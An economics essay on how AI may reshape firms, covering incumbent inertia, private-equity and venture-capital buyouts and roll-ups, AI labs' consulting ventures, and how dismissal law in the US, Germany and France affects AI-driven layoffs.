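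**Lobbying.** Established firms can lobby for rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow. Rules written for other purposes can also favor large firms. Hypercompetition cites a 2023 study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, which found that concentration among suppliers of web technology rose 17% after the European Union began enforcing its privacy law, GDPR, as websites dropped smaller suppliers and kept the largest. The advantage to large firms may be temporary, since most of the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers.

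Slow decline can be the most profitable choice. Suppose a firm will earn $10 million next year, its profits will then shrink by 10% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. If its managers do nothing, the business is worth $50 million. Restructuring that kept profits at $10 million a year would raise that value to $100 million. So if restructuring costs more than $50 million, the owners are better off accepting the shrinking profits. Many integrated steel mills closed instead of trying to convert, and some of those decisions may have been sensible.

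Four of these five responses let an incumbent survive, at least for a while, without changing its staffing much. A startup can therefore succeed as a business without forcing incumbents to restructure.

### Slow turnover, fast replacement or absorption

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the largest gains from AI will need new organisations. In November 2025 he argued that established organisations mostly add AI to existing routines, such as drafting memos, and gain only a little (Odd Lots' *Tyler Cowen on Why AI Hasn't Changed the World Yet* (2025)). He expected organisations built around AI to take 20 years or more to transform the economy.

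Cowen expects the speed of adjustment to depend on how easily organisations go out of business and new ones start. In an October 2024 column (Advisor Perspectives' *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*), he wrote that programming and media companies can lose their customers quickly, while state universities and charities can perform badly for decades. In May 2026 he estimated that 40 to 50% of the American economy, including government, higher education and healthcare, would be very slow to adjust (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

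In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that as AI improves, the people and rules around it limit the results more. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but regulators approve drugs at the same speed, patients get few of the extra drugs. He expects AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point. Over 20 years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make the economy about 10% larger.

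His prediction about which sectors would change first fits the evidence fairly well so far. Indian IT companies can lose work quickly, and they have had to cut prices. His timing was less accurate, or at least hard to test. In the 2024 column, he wrote that programming consultancies that failed to keep pace would be gone in a year or two. Nearly two years later, four of the largest Indian companies were still growing, though slowly. However, they may have adapted just enough to keep pace.

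Cowen's own comparison with the car industry shows how long replacement can take even when the entrant is clearly better. Toyota's methods outperformed those of General Motors (GM) in the 1970s. In 1984, the two companies opened a joint factory in California, where many former GM workers soon built much better-quality cars under Toyota's system. GM was still slow to adopt the system elsewhere. Its share of American vehicle sales fell from about 45% in 1980 to about 20% in 2009, when it filed for bankruptcy.

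A large firm could also set up its own AI-based unit and move work to it, as steel companies did when they built minimills and retail chains did when they opened new kinds of store. Cowen expects startups to matter more in India, which has fewer large established firms than the United States (Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*).

Others expect startups to replace incumbents much sooner. In 2025 Y Combinator asked founders to consider starting, for example, a law firm staffed with AI agents, instead of selling AI to existing law firms. Their argument is that AI improves every few months, while a large firm may need years to renegotiate jobs, contracts and software. A startup can also rent computing and AI models as it grows, whereas Toyota had to build factories and ship cars. If AI agents can run most of a service, hiring and training people no longer limit how quickly the startup can expand.

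This argument is strongest for services that customers can try cheaply and check easily. Elsewhere, startups also have to get past licences, long contracts and customers who rarely consider switching, and a better model doesn't remove any of these barriers. A startup that grows as fast as the one in the earlier example still has only a small share of a large market after six years, unless its prices are far lower than the incumbents'.

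The third view is that incumbents will absorb the technology. David Teece argued in 1986 that when an innovation is easy to copy, much of the profit goes to firms that own the other things needed to sell it, such as distribution, a brand and customer support. AI models are easier to obtain than any of these. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, told Reuters in October that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. Their rising earnings support that, as do the arrangements Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis made with Anthropic.

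But a firm can add AI to its products without restructuring. If Thomson Reuters sells a better legal assistant, the law firms that buy it may be able to employ fewer junior lawyers, while Thomson Reuters may keep much the same structure. Incumbents that can more easily keep their customers this way face less pressure to reorganise.

The three views lead to different predictions for the next few years. If startups are replacing incumbents, they should start winning renewals of large existing contracts at prices that cover their own costs. If incumbents are absorbing AI, they should keep those contracts and their margins. If Cowen is right, prices should fall and more firms should close in programming and media, while universities and hospitals change little. Indian IT services are the most useful industry to watch because contracts are large, companies report their sales every quarter, and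 clients have already asked for lower prices.

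## 2025 to 2026: investors, buyouts and dismissal law

A startup can put pressure on a large firm only by competing for its customers. Owners can act more directly because they choose who runs the firm, and they may gain from changes that its current managers would not propose. New managers' options depend partly on where the staff work. Dismissing 400 people takes much longer and costs much more in Germany or France than in most of the United States.

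### How owners overrule managers

An activist investor buys a small stake in a company, campaigns for changes and may ask other shareholders to replace the directors. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Meta to cut its staff costs by at least 20%. In November the hedge fund TCI told Alphabet that it employed too many people and paid them too much. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts that month, and Alphabet announced 12,000 in January 2023.

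Neither fund could have won a vote, because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. The letters may have mattered little, since growth had slowed and Meta's share price had collapsed. Better evidence comes from a 2015 study by Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Hyunseob Kim, who tracked American factories through census records. Factories became more productive after an activist hedge fund targeted the company that owned them, mostly in industries with strong competition, while workers' pay stagnated. Pressure from shareholders may therefore work best on firms that already face strong competition.

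A founder with voting control can ignore activist investors, but can also make deep cuts without fear of removal, as Jack Dorsey did at Block. Hired managers protected by takeover laws tended to avoid such decisions. A founder with a large stake keeps much more of the extra profit than a hired manager does, which may explain the difference.

A takeover can remove the old management altogether. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and said the following April that its staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The service kept running, though with more faults, and advertising revenue fell by about half. AI took over little or none of the departed staff's work, so the case shows how many jobs a new owner can cut but is weak evidence about whether AI can replace workers.

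New chief executives don't reliably restructure either. Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire reported in 2022 that wages at American firms were 6% lower five years after a manager with a business degree took over. They found no rise in sales, productivity or investment. These executives apparently changed how the firms divided their income more than how the firms operated.

### What earlier buyouts did to jobs

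In a buyout, an investor, usually a private equity firm, buys control of a company largely with borrowed money. The investor appoints the board, often gives senior managers shares, and plans to sell within several years. Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues published the standard American study in 2014. They followed 3,200 companies, with about 150,000 workplaces, that investors bought between 1980 and 2005, and compared them with others similar in industry, size, age and past growth.

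Employment at the acquired companies' existing workplaces fell by 3% over two years, relative to the comparison group, and by 6% over five. But these companies also opened and bought more workplaces than the comparison group did. Including those workplaces, the net loss was under 1% of initial employment. Jobs created plus jobs destroyed were higher than in the comparison group by 13% of employment over two years. Productivity rose mainly because the new owners closed weak workplaces faster and opened better ones, much as American retail chains did in the 1990s.

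A later study by much the same team extended the data to 2013 and found that the average combined two opposite results. In the two years after a buyout, employment fell by about 13% at companies that had been listed on a stock exchange and rose by about 13% at those that had been privately held. Labour productivity at the acquired companies rose by roughly 8%. Investors may pick companies that were about to improve anyway, and comparing them with companies that had grown at similar rates can't fully remove that problem.

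These figures don't show which jobs were lost. Olsson and Tåg (2016), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, used Swedish records that link workers to their employers. They found that buyouts had no general effect on workers' risk of becoming unemployed, but that in less productive firms the risk doubled for people whose tasks were routine or easy to move abroad. Olsson and Tåg argue that the earlier managers had put off automation and offshoring, and that the new owners would not accept further delay.

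This is the most direct evidence that a change of owner can overcome organisational inertia, though it is weakened because the data don't separate automation from offshoring. The effect appeared only where performance was poor, so it doesn't suggest that a buyer could get the same result from a well-run firm.

### Buying the customers along with the company

Since about 2023, venture capital firms, which normally back startups, have been buying ordinary service businesses to rebuild them around AI. Many of these deals are roll-ups, in which an investor buys several small firms in one trade and combines them. Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* names General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Thrive Capital and 8VC as committed to the strategy in trades such as accounting, IT services, insurance and law.

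Contrary Research cites an investor at Slow Ventures who thinks selling software to such firms takes too long and customers resist paying, so the fund would rather buy an established operator, give it the software and use the extra cash to buy the next one. Suppose an accounting firm has $10 million in revenue and $1.5 million in profit, and AI could double the profit. A supplier might charge $300,000 a year for the software, and would still depend on the partners to reorganise. An owner would keep all of the extra $1.5 million a year. If such firms sell for six times annual profit, doubling the profit would also raise the firm's value from $9 million to $18 million.

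The buyer gets the incumbent's customers, licences, records and reputation, which are the things an AI-native startup finds hardest to obtain. It can then introduce the jobs and processes that an entrant would have designed. In effect, revenue from existing customers funds the experiment, and the buyer doesn't have to persuade them to switch.

A buyer still has to replace the firm's existing design, though. It takes over the old staff, software and routines, so it pays the adjustment costs that a startup avoids. It also may not know which jobs to cut.

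The investor General Catalyst says the companies it backs aim to double their profit margins, often to 30 or 40%, and to raise annual growth from single digits to 10 to 20%. To go from a 15% margin to 30% at the same prices, a firm with $100 of revenue has to cut its costs from $85 to $70. If wages are $60 and AI adds $4 in costs, the firm has to save $19 on wages, or almost a third. The growth target includes acquisitions, so a firm with $100 million in sales can grow by 15% just by buying a competitor with $15 million in sales.

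Investors have reported fewer results than targets. General Catalyst told TechCrunch in 2025 that Titan, its IT services company, had automated 38% of typical tasks in pilots. Automating 38% of tasks may save more or less than 38% of working hours, and a pilot may not lead to a smaller team. General Catalyst also backed Crescendo, a customer service company that bought the outsourcing company PartnerHero in 2024 to combine AI agents with human ones.

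Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of Thrive Capital, keeps the businesses it buys and helps run them. In February 2026 it put $100 million into Shield Technology Partners, which buys stakes in small and medium-sized IT firms and uses AI for work such as resolving support requests, according to Bloomberg's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026). Thrive Holdings had about $1 billion to invest at the time. Hornstein reports a further $2 billion round in *SoftBank, Altimeter, D1 to Invest in Thrive Holdings’ $2 Billion Financing*.

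OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025 and agreed to place researchers and engineers inside Thrive Holdings' companies (OpenAI, 2025). The partnership started with accounting and IT services, where much of the work is high-volume and rule-based. Thrive Capital is also a large investor in OpenAI, so each has a reason to present the other's results favourably.

The deals have since grown from local firms to listed companies. In May 2026 Long Lake, a startup backed by General Catalyst, agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT) for about $6.3 billion. Long Lake began by buying firms that manage homeowners' associations. The price of $9.50 a share was 60% above the previous close, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026). Amex GBT arranges travel for large companies and keeps about 96% of its clients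 from year to year. Its chief executive described the deal as combining Long Lake's AI with customer relationships "built over decades", Business Travel News reports.

Just to earn back that premium, Long Lake has to raise profit per share by 60%, assuming the shares were fairly priced before and investors keep valuing the company at the same multiple of its profit. Hospitality Today's *Long Lake’s transformation plan for Amex GBT will take years* (2026) reports that executives and analysts expect some early savings but a long rebuild. A new owner can settle within a day who makes the decisions, but the redesign still takes about as long as it would have without the buyout.

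Trian, an activist investor that already owned about a fifth of the fund manager Janus Henderson, agreed in December 2025 to buy the rest with General Catalyst, in a deal worth about $7.4 billion. Shareholders had approved it by April 2026, according to Catenaa.

Judging by earlier buyouts, employment is more likely to fall at listed companies such as Amex GBT than at small accounting firms. But those buyouts are only a rough guide, because the buyers weren't relying on a technology that improved every few months.

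### Engineers from the AI laboratories

A firm can now hire people from an AI laboratory to redesign its work without changing owners. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and other partners (OpenAI, 2026). The company sends "forward deployed engineers" to work inside a client. They look for the places where AI would be most valuable, choose a few processes with the client's leaders, and then build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and controls.

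OpenAI's consulting venture was valued at $14 billion, and McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini may have invested in a company that will take their own clients (Axios, *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*, 2026). The venture started with about 150 engineers and specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy that OpenAI agreed to buy. In July it moved to buy a second firm, Northslope (Dina, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, 2026).

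Anthropic set up a similar company with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The company has about $1.5 billion in committed capital and focuses on mid-sized businesses, according to Fortune (2026). Its first purchase was Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that had been working with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). By August the company was called Ode and had about 160 engineers, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

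If these engineers have solved the same problem for other clients, they should make redesign cheaper. That would weaken the case for waiting, as in the earlier example of a department with 1,000 employees.

The Spanish bank BBVA was an early client and also invested in OpenAI's venture. Its staff had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed adding AI agents to check the other agents' output, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. If one answer in five is still wrong, the bank needs people to check every answer.

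Engineers are also scarce. 赵 reports that a client typically gets one to five of them for months to years. With three per client and six months per job, 150 engineers could serve 100 clients a year. OpenAI's partners have more than 2,000 businesses in their portfolios, so serving each business once would take 20 years, or under seven with 450 engineers. The ventures will matter more if other consultants can copy their designs.

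Firms may not restructure even if redesign becomes cheaper. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would build tools that fit the way staff already work and give clinicians more time for patients. This could be very useful, but it would not change how the practices are structured. Private equity firms can go further in companies they control, because they can order the changes that the engineers make possible. This may be why both laboratories wanted them as partners.

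### The same cut in America and Germany

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, provided it doesn't discriminate or break a contract. The federal WARN Act usually requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Federal law doesn't require severance pay.

In Germany, an employer with more than ten staff that wants to make someone redundant has to show that the job has really gone and that it has no other suitable post for them. Courts generally accept a decision to automate as a valid reason without asking whether it was wise. But the employer has to weigh age, length of service, dependants and severe disability when choosing among comparable employees, so it can't simply keep the people it prefers.

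Many German workplaces also have a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. A firm with more than 20 employees must negotiate major changes with the council and agree on a "social plan" to compensate employees for their losses. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board can impose the plan. The council can delay job cuts and make them more expensive, but it can't veto them.

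In the table's example, the department with 1,000 employees cuts 400 jobs that each pay $80,000 a year, and the workers who leave have been there for ten years. The American firm voluntarily pays them a week's salary for each year of service. The German firm needs six months of talks and pays half a month's salary for each year, a common rule of thumb.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
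| Pay during talks | None | 6 months |
| Pay during notice | 2 months | 4 months |
| Severance | 2.3 months | 5 months |
| **Total per job** | 4.3 months | 15 months |
| **Total for 400 jobs** | $11.5m | $40m |

The $28.5 million difference is about a year of the department's net savings. The cut can still save money in Germany over five years, but a firm that expects to replace the arrangement within two years has much less reason to make it. Staff keep working during the negotiations and notice period, so not all of that pay is wasted. The long lead time also gives a German firm a reason to open negotiations before the AI is ready, which an American firm doesn't need to do.

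French law names technological change as a valid reason for dismissal. But an employer with at least 50 staff that dismisses ten or more within 30 days must prepare a plan to limit job losses and help people find other work, and the state must approve it. For 250 or more dismissals, consultation with employee representatives can take four months. These representatives can also affect AI projects well before any layoffs. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools because it had begun piloting them before it finished consulting the representatives.

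European firms therefore often pay people to leave. In January 2024 the German software company SAP announced a restructuring to focus more on AI, relying mainly on voluntary departures and retraining. The restructuring eventually covered 9,000 to 10,000 jobs worldwide and cost about €3 billion, or roughly €300,000 per job. SAP still expected to end 2024 with about as many employees as before, because it was hiring elsewhere in the company.

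Waiting for people to leave is cheaper but slower. If 15% leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, a department shrinks from 1,000 to 600 in just over three years. At 8% a year, it takes about six years.

### Unions that sell the right to automate

A union can block a profitable change, as happened for years under the rules in Minnesota's iron mines, or accept it in return for compensation. In 1960, longshoremen on the American West Coast let employers mechanise the docks. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for pensions and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered workers. The agreement settled in advance how the two sides would share the gains, which had not happened in the mines.

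The 2025 union contract for East and Gulf Coast ports keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Las Vegas hotel workers won a contract in 2023 that entitles them to $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000, which might make an employer hesitate but wouldn't stop a change that saved a full salary every year. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most firms that could replace office staff with AI face no such terms.

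### Proposals to report or tax AI layoffs

American politicians have mostly proposed measuring how many jobs AI eliminates before trying to prevent the losses. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether automation contributed to the job losses. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had said yes. Amazon was one of them, even though its chief executive had predicted job losses from AI.

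In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Companies would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, which the monthly counts of announced layoffs don't include. But employers would still decide which layoffs and vacancies to call AI-related, and New York's experience suggests that they would report few if doing so could hurt them.

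Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, and in April 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments consider taxes related to automated labour. A charge for each AI layoff would slow restructuring most at firms with many existing staff and hardly affect AI-native startups. It would also encourage firms to give another reason for layoffs, or to stop hiring instead of laying people off. A tax on AI use would reach both existing firms and startups, but it would apply to a hospital that uses AI to help nurses as well as to a call centre that uses it to replace agents.

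### Whether dismissal protection slows automation

Dismissal protection makes it more expensive to replace existing employees, but it also makes hiring riskier. Suppose a worker costs $65,000 a year, dismissal costs $60,000, and there is a 10% chance each year that the firm will need to dismiss the person. A new employee then costs $71,000 a year on average. If AI can do the work for $68,000, the firm would hire a person if dismissal were free, but the expected dismissal cost makes AI cheaper. Replacing an existing employee, however, would save only $5,000 a year even if AI's price fell to $60,000, so the firm would need 12 years to recover the cost of dismissal.

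The American evidence supports both effects. In a 2007 study, David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler examined what happened after state courts gave workers more protection against unfair dismissal, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. They found that fewer new firms opened and fewer workers changed jobs. Factories used more capital per worker but became less efficient overall, as measured by total factor productivity. Employment also grew strongly, which the theory doesn't predict. The economists called their findings tentative.

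Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Giorgio Presidente found more industrial robots where institutions favour workers, particularly in industries with expensive equipment, where a strike can do the most damage. Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind reported in 2016 that sectors making risky, innovative investments were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. Under such protection, a firm might buy a proven robot but avoid an uncertain redesign that it may have to reverse. Introducing AI in offices currently looks more like the uncertain redesign.

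The best evidence on automation under strong job protection comes from German factories. In a 2021 paper, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues studied the spread of robots from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but workers already in the factories were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to new tasks with the same employer. Employment fell because the factories hired fewer young people.

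A robot takes years to install, which gives a factory time to retrain some workers and wait for others to retire. If AI can take over an office task within months, firms in countries with strong protection against dismissal may be overstaffed for much longer.
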